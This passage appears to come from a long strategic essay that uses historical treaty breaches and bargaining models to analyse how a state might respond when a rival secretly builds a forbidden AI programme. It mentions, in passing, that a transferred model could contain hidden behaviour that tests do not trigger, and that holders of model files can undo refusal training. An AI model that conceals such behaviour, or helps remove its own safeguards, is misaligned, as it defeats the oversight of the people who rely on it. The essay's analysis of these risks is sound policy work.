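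Perkovich suggests that a party may cheat because an agreement no longer suits it. If the military balance has changed since the signing, the disadvantaged side will be tempted to cheat or leave, and Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. He argues that breaking the treaty in secret was still illegitimate, but that the parties may need to adjust a treaty's limits to save it. The United States might have tried harder to do this if it had thought the INF Treaty worth saving. By 2019 it also wanted missiles that could counter China, which the treaty had never bound.

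### North Korea, 1993–94 and from 2002

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had admitted, perhaps enough for one or two bombs. When they asked to inspect further, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded enough spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon that it could extract plutonium for several more bombs.

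Much of the shift in power was therefore still to come, and the Americans knew where the reactor was. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone 2016) says that Defense Secretary William Perry urged President Clinton to bomb it. Perry warned that attacking would be more dangerous in two or three years, when North Korea would be making a dozen bombs a year. Perry's own memoir treats the strike more as a contingency plan than a recommendation.

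North Korea could not threaten American cities, but its artillery could hit Seoul, and American planners expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. Clinton prepared sanctions and reinforcements instead of attacking. After former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. Roberts writes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important part in persuading North Korea's leaders.

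This was accommodation. The freeze halted the remaining shift at Yongbyon for eight years, but the agreement postponed any full accounting for the completed shift, the plutonium that North Korea might already have had, until the new reactors were well advanced.

In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a route to the bomb that the freeze did not physically block. It then stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and began to extract plutonium from the stored fuel. The Bush administration, by then preparing to invade Iraq, turned to sanctions and talks among six countries. In 2006 Perry and Ashton Carter, a former Pentagon colleague, publicly called for a strike on a long-range missile that North Korea was about to test. Bush did not order one. The missile failed soon after launch, and North Korea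 tested its first nuclear bomb three months later.

American governments have never formally accepted North Korea's nuclear weapons, but neither sanctions nor negotiations have removed them, and North Korea has built many more. Of these cases, this one comes closest to full acquiescence, though the United States got there after a series of remedies failed and never announced it as a choice.

Silverstone points out in New America's article that people will condemn Clinton's decision if North Korea ever uses its weapons, and praise it if the regime collapses peacefully.

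### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

American officials debated attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s and China in the early 1960s over their nuclear weapons programmes. Neither country broke a treaty by building a nuclear weapon, but the debates are still useful because they show what a government did when it feared a rival's weapon and had no agreement to consider.

Calls for preventive war on the Soviet Union continued after its first nuclear test in 1949. Most of the shift in power was still to come, since the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. In April 1950 a government study, NSC 68, predicted that within four years the Soviet Union could launch an attack that threatened America's survival. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, told a crowd in Boston that the country would suffer if it sat idly by. Many military officers and strategists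 agreed.

In the model, the motive for war is close to its strongest at this point, yet Truman and then Eisenhower rejected preventive war. NSC 68 itself argued against it and for a large military build-up, which the United States carried out openly. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe, so a war would have been very damaging even when the Soviet Union had few bombs.

China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about acting together against the Chinese programme, but Soviet leaders showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance in Asia and that a strike would probably only delay it. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than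 attack without provocation.

### What the cases have in common

The answers in this table are judgements about what leaders believed at the time.

| Case | Could the gain be matched? | Was more loss expected? | Could the cheater retaliate terribly? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933–36 | Yes, but slowly | By France, yes; Britain expected to recover | Britain feared bombing and a long war | Protest, a naval agreement and rearmament |
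| Soviet germ weapons, from 1989 | Yes, but nobody wanted to | Little | Yes, with nuclear weapons | Private pressure and incomplete inspections |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | No need, as it could be demolished | Only if a wider defence followed | Yes, with nuclear weapons | Public pressure, then demolition |
| 9M729 missile, 2014–19 | Yes | Some | Yes, with nuclear weapons | Sanctions, then withdrawal and matching |
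| North Korea, 1993–94 | The US was already far stronger | Yes | Yes, against Seoul | A freeze in return for aid |
| North Korea, from 2002 | The US was already far stronger | Yes | Yes, against Seoul | Sanctions and talks, then acquiescence in practice |
| Soviet bomb, 1940s to 1950 (no treaty) | The US was ahead | Yes, a great deal | In Europe, yes | An open build-up |
| Chinese bomb, 1963–64 (no treaty) | The US was ahead | Little | Not with nuclear weapons | Acquiescence |

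China's case fits the bargaining theory best. The United States could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it expected to lose little power and doubted that the effects of a strike would last. British policy in 1936 also fits, if leaders really believed that rearmament would restore the balance. The three Soviet and Russian breaches are consistent with the theory but hardly test it, because the cheater's second-strike capability and the small or removable gains would each have been enough to rule out an attack.

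The American decisions not to attack in 1950 and 1994 are harder to explain. In both cases officials expected a large further loss and had the means to attack, and the rival was far weaker than it would soon be. The theory still fits both cases if officials expected war to do too much harm, which is plausible. But the theory can't be tested if its defenders can always raise their estimate of that harm after the event.

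A better explanation may be that leaders doubted force would settle anything. Silverstone's article describes Bismarck's decision not to attack France in 1875, when it was recovering quickly from its defeat by Germany. General Moltke estimated that 100,000 more German soldiers would die if Germany waited for a French war of revenge in 1877. Bismarck accepted that Germany would probably become more vulnerable and did not dispute that it could win. He refused because he expected the rest of Europe to unite against Germany if it attacked without provocation. Victory would itself have shifted power against Germany, a possibility that the basic model leaves out.

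In his interview, Silverstone says that in 2,500 years of history he has found only two preventive attacks that did not provoke escalating hostility toward the attacker: Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. He is a committed critic of preventive war, and other scholars might judge some of his cases differently. Still, Rome succeeded by destroying its enemy completely, which nobody could do to a nuclear power.

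Allies also mattered more than the two-state model allows. Britain stopped France in 1936, and South Korea would have suffered most from an American strike in 1994. Countries not threatened by a breach may do little to help. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and that East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's.

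The governments that discovered these breaches usually had options besides fighting or giving in. They rearmed, bargained, applied pressure or left the treaty, and usually acquiesced fully only after other remedies had failed. This counts against the claim that no other response would work, but less than it seems to, because in most of these cases another response was available only because the violator's gain could be removed or matched.

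The record is also too small to show how often governments choose force. The table covers only six breaches, three of them Soviet or Russian and two North Korean, and it leaves out Iran and the 1981 strike on Iraq. Breaches that nobody discovered are missing, as are any that governments found and kept secret. If governments hide the cases in which they can do nothing, acquiescence is more common than the public record suggests.

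No weapon in the table helped its owner build the next one much faster. The United States could therefore spend five or six years on each of the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile without the military balance changing much. If an AI programme's fourfold lead grew to fourteenfold in a single year, as in the earlier example, waiting that long would be far more dangerous.

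## Responses between acquiescence and war

If the cheater's lead could more than triple within a year, the side that discovered the cheating needs a response that works within months. It has several options besides war. The last premise of the argument that it must choose between acquiescence and war is that none of these options would be enough. Testing that premise requires working out how much a response would have to achieve.

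The finder in the earlier example has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, which will fall to 0.2 within a year. With *d* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 a year from fighting, war is worth 3 to the finder and the best peace is worth 1. A response can make peace as good as war by raising *p*₂, the finder's later chance of winning, to about 0.42. It can also do so by bringing the finder benefits that do not depend on its strength in war, worth about 0.22 of the stake every year from next year.

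### Slowing the rise with limited force

Hassling is limited hostile action, such as sabotage or a small strike, that slows a rival's rise without full war. The political scientist Peter Schram argues in *Hassling* (2021) that it can be stabilising, although scholars and officials have usually thought the opposite because a misstep could escalate. The paper models a rising state whose growth rules out any peaceful bargain. Hassling weakens that state, which can shrink the shift in power enough to make a bargain possible again.

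Suppose a campaign of sabotage would hold the finder's later chance of winning at 0.45 instead of 0.2. The finder would lose a tenth of a year's stake and the cheater half of one. Both sides would still do better than in a war. Peace with sabotage is worth 3.15 to the finder, slightly more than war, and 6.25 to the cheater, which would get 3 from a war in which it too lost 0.2 a year.

The sabotage campaign fails if it only keeps the finder's chance at 0.35, because peace is then worth 2.25. It also fails if the finder has to repeat it every year without getting better terms, because the losses from sabotage add up to a whole year's stake. Sabotage that keeps the finder's chance at 0.5 for one more year still postpones the decision, because waiting is then worth 3.7 before subtracting those losses. A year later, the finder faces the same choice, but the cheater has had time to disperse its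 sites.

Schram applies the theory to Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The Syrian case fits the theory well, but full invasions eventually followed in Iraq and Ukraine, so hassling at best postponed the larger war there.

AI may also make it harder to keep hassling limited. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that hostile acts below the level of open conflict could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages of escalation.

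### How skill at sabotage can backfire

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) shows that a strong reputation for sabotage does not always make a finder safer. In its model, the cheater chooses how large a programme to build, and a larger programme adds more to the cheater's chance of winning a later war. The finder sees the programme and then accepts it, hassles or fights. The cheater knows roughly how good the finder is at hassling from its past operations, but the finder may have a secret cyberweapon.

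The finder loses *h*²/*F* if it lowers the cheater's chance of winning by *h*, where a higher *F* means the finder is more skilled at this. Its best choice is *h* = *F*/2, which leaves it better off by *F*/4 than if it left the programme alone. If a war would destroy a total of *W* across both sides, the finder goes to war only if the programme would add more than *W* + *F*/4 to the cheater's chance of winning.

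Suppose the two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, the cheater would win a war today with probability 0.4, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The cheater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the finder is weak at hassling and an 80 per cent chance that it is strong. The cheater can build a programme that even a weak finder would tolerate, or gamble on a larger one that only a strong finder would tolerate.

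| *F* if weak / if strong | Size of programme | Chance of war | Value to a weak finder | Value to a strong finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.225 | None | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 / 0.25 | 0.25 | None | 0.5 | 0.513 |

When the finder's skill doubles, from the first row to the second, the cheater takes the gamble. A strong finder will now tolerate a much larger programme than a weak one, so the extra gain is worth the risk of war. Schram calls this emboldening. In the third row, the weak finder's skill is close to the strong one's, so the cheater can predict the response more accurately, and a strong finder loses half of what it had gained from the cheater's uncertainty. Schram proves that, for a broad class of such models, emboldening and predictability are the only ways greater skill leaves the finder worse off.

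Schram's main example is Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraq for four days after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Schram suggests that this may have led Saddam Hussein to expect further limited strikes if he kept obstructing them, but the United States eventually responded by invading in 2003.

Greater skill at sabotage can also deter cheating. If the finder could wreck any programme reliably and easily, a cheater might not bother to build one. By the time it discovers a programme, the finder cannot change what the cheater expected years earlier, so its skill then matters mainly for whether the cheater rebuilds.

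Schram and Yoder's later paper, *Putting Yourself Out There*, gives a more hopeful reason to keep limited options available. In their model, the possibility of hassling both prevents war and lets a rising state show its intentions by holding back. A likely reason is that even a hostile state holds back out of fear when the only threat is war, but may press on if the worst it expects is sabotage. Holding back when the threat is only sabotage is therefore some evidence of good intentions.

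### Gains that sabotage cannot reach

Schram's examples involve reactors, weapons plants and territory, which a state can destroy or occupy. But sabotage against an AI program, like a larger attack, would leave the cheater's models and knowledge largely intact.

Even if sabotage stopped all further training, the finder's chance of winning could still fall, because the cheater may not yet have put its existing models to full use in its armed forces, factories and laboratories. Sabotage alone would be enough only if those uses accounted for no more than 0.08 of the expected fall of 0.3, or about a quarter. The share is probably larger if the cheater already has a model that can design the weapons the finder fears.

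Theft suits this problem better than destruction because it strengthens the finder without erasing anything. In the earlier example of a twelve-month lead, a single theft did not close the gap, but a finder that also sabotaged the cheater's chips could do better.

### Bargaining over the models

The cheater has good reason to negotiate, because a war is worth 3 to it, while a peace that just satisfied the finder would leave it with 7. Chadefaux's theorem implies that the two should reach a deal if they can bargain over the source of the cheater's power. But that source is a set of files and skills, which the cheater cannot easily share, lock up or destroy in a way that the finder can check.

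The cheater could let the finder use its models over a network. That access might be worth 0.22 a year, but it would not change *p*₂, because the cheater could cut the connection during any quarrel. Handing over the model files would raise *p*₂, because the cheater could not take them back. The finder could test whether the model was as good as promised, but learning whether the cheater had kept a better one, or whether the model contained hidden behaviour that tests did not trigger, would be much harder. Both states would then also have a capability that their agreement was meant to prevent.

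Under joint control, the cheater would keep its data centres running but let the finder shut them down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar deal, which the United States and China make in 2029. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the two countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction".

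*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways the United States and China could destroy each other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Each side could use a kill switch. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

After a breach, the finder could ask the cheater to put its existing chips under a similar arrangement. This would limit the remaining shift in power, but a kill switch destroys only chips, so the cheater could still run its models on any chips it had hidden. Rodriguez and Cox, writing about the same plan, estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. They add that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.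 That is reassuring about a new covert programme, but less so about a cheater that is already ahead.

Freezing AI software while the number of chips grows creates another danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal failed then, software progress would resume with about 10,000 times as much computing power. A finder that accepted such terms might avoid a fall to 0.2 this year but face a much faster fall later. It would do better to insist on limiting chips too.

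The cheater could instead shut the programme down and delete its models. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off, but not that every copy of the models has been deleted. They could look for the chips needed to run a remaining copy, since a copy that never runs does little harm. But the cheater could restore the programme quickly if inspections ended.

The finder can accept a shutdown without being certain that it is honest. If an honest shutdown would keep the finder's chance at 0.5 and a false one would let it fall to 0.2, the shutdown is good enough as long as the finder thinks a false one is less than about 26 per cent likely. Suppose that after the breach the finder thinks a hidden site is 60 per cent likely. If inspectors would find such a site 80 per cent of the time and they find nothing, the finder should lower its estimate to 23 per cent, which is just low enough.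 If they would find it only 70 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 31 per cent, which is too high. The breach raises the standard that inspections must meet, because a finder that had started at 30 per cent would accept much weaker inspections.

In a permitted catch-up period, the cheater stops while the finder does the forbidden work until the two are level, so nothing has to be destroyed. This takes a year in the twelve-month example. The cheater would have to stop all training. Evidence on downloadable models suggests that a cheater that gave up only pretraining could still advance at half speed, which would put it at level 8 when the finder reached level 4.

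The cheater would worry that the finder might not stop at 4. If the finder kept going, the cheater could restart, and it would not fall far behind if it could see the finder's progress. This makes the finder's promise easier to enforce than most. The cheater's promise is harder to enforce, because the finder has to be sure there is no other secret site. The two could proceed in monthly steps, so that either would lose little if the other broke off. But they would also be doing more of the work they had agreed was dangerous.

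### Making the cheater's lead matter less

Those bargains depend on the cheater's cooperation, but the finder can offset the cheater's lead on its own by strengthening its nuclear forces, computer networks and infrastructure so that the lead brings less power. If this works, it raises *p*₂ even if the cheater never admits the breach.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. These aims suit a finder that has just learned it is behind. The strategy also calls for a more resilient AI industry, which would help protect a finder's catch-up effort if the cheater attacked to preserve its lead.

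In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence about each other, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. They would also disperse and harden their AI infrastructure and prepare society for disruption. Each would keep enough ways to retaliate that an attacker could not expect to go unpunished. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive AI strategy.

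Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields, so no single moment would bring complete dominance. If he is right, the state that discovers cheating is unlikely to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in one year and has time to adapt. But his strategy also requires each state to keep up in AI, and a state that discovers irreversible cheating has already fallen behind.

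Offsetting fails when the threat develops faster than the defence. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the world would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, far more than military planners prepare for.

Resilience also has the unwanted effect of making fighting more attractive, because a finder that would suffer less in a war has a lower *c*. The effect is small here, since lowering *c* from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the later chance the finder needs from 0.42 to 0.43.

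### Restraint by the state that is ahead

The finder might tolerate the cheater's lead if it believed the cheater would not abuse it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how a leading state could make others believe this. They write about the United States and assume that its AI might one day let it threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". Restraint means choosing not to trample despite having the power to do so. In the condition for war, restraint does not change *p*₂ but improves the terms the weaker state expects in peace.

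Their central result is that a promise of restraint holds only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominating its rival. Ordinary damage to its reputation may be far too small a loss, since a state with overwhelming power has less need of other states' goodwill. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one and would be willing to spend the same amount.

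A restrained leader's intentions can also change. Suppose being trampled would be five times as bad for the weaker state as fighting now. Under Patell and Guest's formula, the weaker state should attack if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the leader will turn aggressive. Either a new government or the experience of holding power might cause this change.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures that Washington could combine:

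- Regular diplomacy would let it renew its assurances and learn whether others believed them.
- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.
- Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action.

Most of these would do little for a state just caught cheating. A public promise is credible partly because breaking it would damage the state's reputation, and the cheater has already risked its reputation for an advantage in AI. Anyone who holds a model's files can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Patell and Guest also note that a rival would have to be confident that it knew about all of the leading state's powerful AI systems, and the cheating has just shown why that confidence would be misplaced.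 If the cheater is an authoritarian state, it may also lack an independent legislature to restrain its leaders.

A change of leaders might be more convincing. Promises are usually less credible because intentions can change, but after a breach that possibility could help the cheater. Under Gorbachev, who had not been in charge when construction began, the Soviet Union admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. A cheater could dismiss the officials behind the secret programme and let the finder question them. The finder would still have to judge whether they had acted on their own.

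Among Patell and Guest's proposals, escrow depends least on trust. The leading state would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which the state could house in another jurisdiction and still use remotely. That solves the problem of when to return the assets, because the chips could stay there indefinitely.

On the earlier figures, a cheater that promised the finder 0.22 of the stake every year would gain about 2.2 years' stake by breaking that promise for good, so the deposited chips would have to be worth at least that much to it. An amount that looks enormous today could become trivial if AI made the cheater much richer, so the deposit might have to grow. The cheater might also try to take the chips by force. The host could destroy them first, but only if it noticed in time.

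Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would automatically disable a state's key assets if it struck first. Both would need software that can recognise an attack even when one side is trying to deceive it. Making a weapon stop working when it crosses a border is easier, because the software only has to detect the weapon's location. In either case, the cheater could secretly build other weapons without the restriction.

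Partial reassurance may still prevent an attack if the finder is unsure how dangerous the lead is. Suppose the finder thinks a strategic monopoly is possible with probability 0.5, that the cheater would get it within a year with probability 0.8, and that the cheater would use it to strip the finder of all its bargaining power with probability 0.9. The chance of disaster is then 36 per cent, above the 26 per cent at which a finder at 0.5 attacks. If escrow and new leaders lowered the last probability to 0.6, the chance of disaster would fall to 24 per cent and the finder would hold off. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may also expect to catch up or find other advantages, in which case the promise of restraint has to hold only until then.

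### Sanctions and the supply of chips

Economic pressure can affect both parts of the finder's calculation. Denying the cheater chips slows its programme and so raises *p*₂. Broader sanctions let the finder offer relief in exchange for concessions. If the sanctions cost the cheater 0.3 of the stake every year, it should be willing to concede up to that much to have them lifted, which is more than the 0.22 the finder needs. The finder would keep this leverage even as its chance of winning a war fell, as long as it and its allies could afford to reimpose the sanctions.

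Schram cites work by McCormack and Pascoe showing that sanctions, like hassling, can be a cheaper alternative to preventive war. Both depend on acting before the shift is complete. Suppose the cheater's stock of AI chips doubles every year and the finder cuts off all new supplies. The cheater keeps the chips it has:

| Time since the cut-off | Stock without the cut-off | Stock with it | Reduction |
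|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1 | 6% |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1 | 29% |
| 1 year | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 years | 8 | 1 | 88% |

A state that discovers cheating and will lose most of its power within six months gains little from cutting off the cheater's access to advanced chips, while one that expects a slow decline over several years might need no other response. Smuggling would weaken the cut-off, and a cheater that made its own advanced chips could largely ignore it.

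IFP, an American think tank, recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and fewer gaps in the controls on AI chips, to extend the American lead. It also wants to stop rivals from copying American models by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures are for a state that is ahead. If the state that discovered the cheating had fallen behind, it would still want to keep the chip controls, but it would probably be trying to distil its rival's models itself.

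Sanctions often take longest to organise when allies disagree about the evidence. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this with a "snapback" mechanism, which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent for automatic punishment. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. UN sanctions on Iran returned under this mechanism in September 2025. Two states that wanted something similar for AI would have to write it into the original agreement, because the cheater would have no reason to accept it after a breach.

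Rapid growth can weaken sanctions that work at first. If the cheater's economy grew by 20 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, a fixed loss from sanctions would shrink to about a sixth of its original share of the economy after ten years. Sanctions are therefore more useful for securing an early settlement than for enforcing one indefinitely.

### What the finder at 0.5 needs

To avoid war, a finder whose later chance is heading for 0.2 has to prevent about three-quarters of the expected fall. A single response may not be enough. Suppose offsetting would add 0.08 to its later chance, restrictions on chips 0.07, and a copy of the cheater's best model 0.08. Together they would raise that chance to 0.43. The left side of the condition would then be 0.113, below the threshold of 0.12, so the finder would have no reason to attack.

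However, the responses may interfere with each other. A cheater is unlikely to hand over its best model while the finder is restricting its chips, and without the model the total is only 0.35. The finder would have to offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for something worth more. Offsetting is the easiest to combine with the others, because the cheater does not have to agree to it and may not notice all of it.

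The target of 0.42 assumes that the cheater will keep everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If war would also cost the cheater 0.2 a year, the savings are 0.4 a year, and the target falls quickly if the finder can keep some of them:

| Share of the savings that the finder keeps | Later chance of winning it needs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| A quarter | 0.32 |
| Half | 0.22 |

Sanctions, escrow and the cheater's need for trade all help the finder keep a larger share of the savings. A finder that keeps a quarter of them could reach its target with offsetting and chip restrictions alone, and one that keeps half is almost at its target before it does anything.

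The target also depends on patience. It is 0.46 if *d* is 0.95 and about 0.33 if *d* is 0.8, so it takes a stronger response to keep leaders from fighting when they care more about the distant future.

These responses all require a reasonable estimate of the future position of the state that discovered the cheating. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would bring. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last.

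The finder may need time to make that judgement and to put slower measures in place. A one-year standstill, with inspectors checking that the cheater's known chips are idle, would keep the finder near 0.5 while it strengthened its defences and negotiated over the models. Sabotage could gain the same year, but with a greater risk of war. The cheater has a strong reason to agree to a standstill, because it would give up a year of progress to protect a peace worth more than twice as much to it as a war. If it refuses, the finder has to rely on measures it can take alone and complete within months.

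## Threatening force in advance to enforce the agreement

Standstills, chip restrictions and escrow all begin after the cheater has gained an advantage. Two states could try to prevent the breach by announcing, when they sign the agreement, that each will attack any forbidden programme it discovers in the other's territory. If each believes the other's threat, neither starts a forbidden programme, so neither has to attack.

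### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose a secret programme would leave the cheater 3 units better off than complying if it finishes, but 7 units worse off if it is attacked first. If *a* is the chance of an attack in time, the expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − *a*) − 7*a*, or 3 − 10*a*. The threat deters cheating once *a* exceeds 30 per cent.

For an attack to come in time, the finder has to discover the programme before it matures and then decide to attack. The 30 per cent is the product of those two chances:

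| Chance of discovery in time | Chance of attack after discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 25% | No threat is enough |
| 30% | 100% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 33% |

If cheating has a 25 per cent chance of being discovered, it is still worth 0.5 to the cheater even when discovery is certain to bring an attack. At those odds, the finder cannot make up for poor intelligence by being more willing to attack.

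A more destructive threat could, in principle, make up for a low chance of discovery. If the cheater would lose 9 in an attack, a 25 per cent chance of discovery would be just enough to deter cheating. With only a 10 per cent chance, the loss would have to be 27. But the more destruction a state threatens against a nuclear-armed rival, the less likely it is to carry out the threat.

The threat also works only if complying keeps a state safe. Suppose the finder might attack by mistake, so a state that keeps the agreement still faces a 10 per cent chance of attack. Compliance is then worth −0.7, and the chance of attack on a cheater has to be 37 per cent to deter cheating.

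### When a state can hide its programme

The calculation so far treats the finder's readiness to attack as fixed. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) let both states choose. In their model, one state secretly decides whether to pay for new military capabilities, which will be ready in the next round. If it does, the watching state sees proof of the programme with probability *s*. If it does not, the watching state never sees proof, so proof is reliable but a lack of proof does not rule out a programme. The watching state then either attacks, which stops any programme, or offers a peaceful division of whatever the two dispute.

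The outcome depends on three other quantities. *E* is the present value of what the new capabilities would gain for the state that builds them, *i* is the cost of building them, and *W* is what a preventive war would destroy.

- If *E* is less than *i*, the programme is not worth building.
- If *E* is more than *i* but less than *W*, the state builds it and the watching state lets it, because a war would destroy more than it saved.
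- If *E* is more than both, the threat of attack deters the programme as long as (1 − *s*)*E* is no greater than *i*.

When investment is fully visible, *s* is 1 and (1 − *s*)*E* is zero. So a state never starts building if doing so would provoke an attack, and peace holds.

When a programme is easy to hide, a state may hope to finish it, and so shift the balance of power, before the other side notices. Neither side can then follow a predictable policy. If the watching state attacked only when it had proof of cheating, its rival would always cheat. If it always attacked, its rival would have no reason to cheat, and there would be no programme to attack. In the model, the rival cheats with probability 1/[*s* + (1 − *s*)*E*/*W*]. A watching state that has detected no cheating keeps the peace with probability *i*/[(1 − *s*)*E*] and otherwise attacks.

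With *E* = 0.5, *W* = 0.2 and *i* = 0.1, this gives:

| Chance that a programme shows | Chance of cheating | Chance of attack without proof | Overall chance of war | Share of wars against an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 75% | 77% | 53% |
| 50% | 57% | 60% | 71% | 36% |
| 70% | 69% | 33% | 66% | 16% |
| 80% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Better detection makes cheating more common at first. A state that finds no sign of cheating is more easily reassured when its intelligence is good, and its rival exploits this. Wars still become rarer, and fewer of them are mistakes. When detection reaches 80 per cent, both cheating and war disappear.

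The wars are so frequent because, with these numbers, war does less harm than the shift in power. Between two states with second-strike capabilities, *W* will usually be larger than *E*, so the model predicts that one state will build its programme even if the other is watching, because it does not expect an attack. A threat of major war between nuclear powers may therefore fail even with excellent intelligence. A threat of limited strikes is easier to believe, but the cheater would lose less if it were carried out.

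In a longer version of the model, an attack only delays the programme, and the watching state can offer its rival better terms for complying. Those concessions may make an attack more tempting, because a successful attack would keep the rival unarmed without any concessions. Greater patience does not always help, since a patient rival may demand larger concessions.

### Iraq, 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to a preventive war, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

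Even after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years. The United States learned about the hidden part only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002 American intelligence agencies presumed that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they did not expect to find much because Iraq was skilled at concealment.

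This is close to what the model predicts when *s* is low, because seeing nothing did not reassure the United States. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active programme by the following March, when the United States invaded. The fit is imperfect because the United States did not wait for the inspectors to finish, and the Bush administration had other motives, including a wish to replace Iraq's government. A state that had once hidden an AI programme would still face a similar problem, since an empty data centre would not prove that it had stopped.

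### Enough transparency, but not too much

Iraq could have tried to prove its innocence by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. They conclude that under any agreement to limit arms, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

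Their model makes the first requirement precise. Let *q* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given month and *t* the chance that monitors catch it that month if it does not. Success is worth *G* more to the cheater than being caught, and the work costs *i*. *R* is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, and the cheater loses it once the breach is known. Cheating does not pay if:

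*d*[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)]*R* ≥ *d*·*q*·*G* − *i*

Suppose *d* is 0.99 a month (roughly 0.9 a year), *G* is worth 30 months' stake, *R* is worth 8 and *i* is 0.1. If the programme has a 5 per cent chance of success each month, monitors need a 13 per cent chance of catching it. They need a 29 per cent chance if the monthly chance of success is 10 per cent, and a 67 per cent chance if it is 20 per cent. If AI speeds up AI research, an agreement that works today may need much closer monitoring in a few years.

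The second requirement limits how intrusive monitoring can be. Inspectors who could catch 67 per cent of programmes might also learn where each data centre gets its power and how to disable it. If the monitoring state would prefer to attack once inspections could catch more than 50 per cent of programmes, an agreement would be possible if inspectors needed to catch 29 per cent, but not if they needed to catch 67 per cent.

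Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side's spies could count without inspections. The INF Treaty talks succeeded in their second round, when both sides thought inspections were less dangerous than before.

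If monitoring reveals no military secrets, though, an agreement is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the injured state learns of a breach as soon as it would have without an agreement and can respond just as well. So irreversible gains alone do not make an AI agreement impossible, provided that complying has not slowed the injured state's response, for instance by leaving it without trained staff or chips.

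### Monitoring data centres

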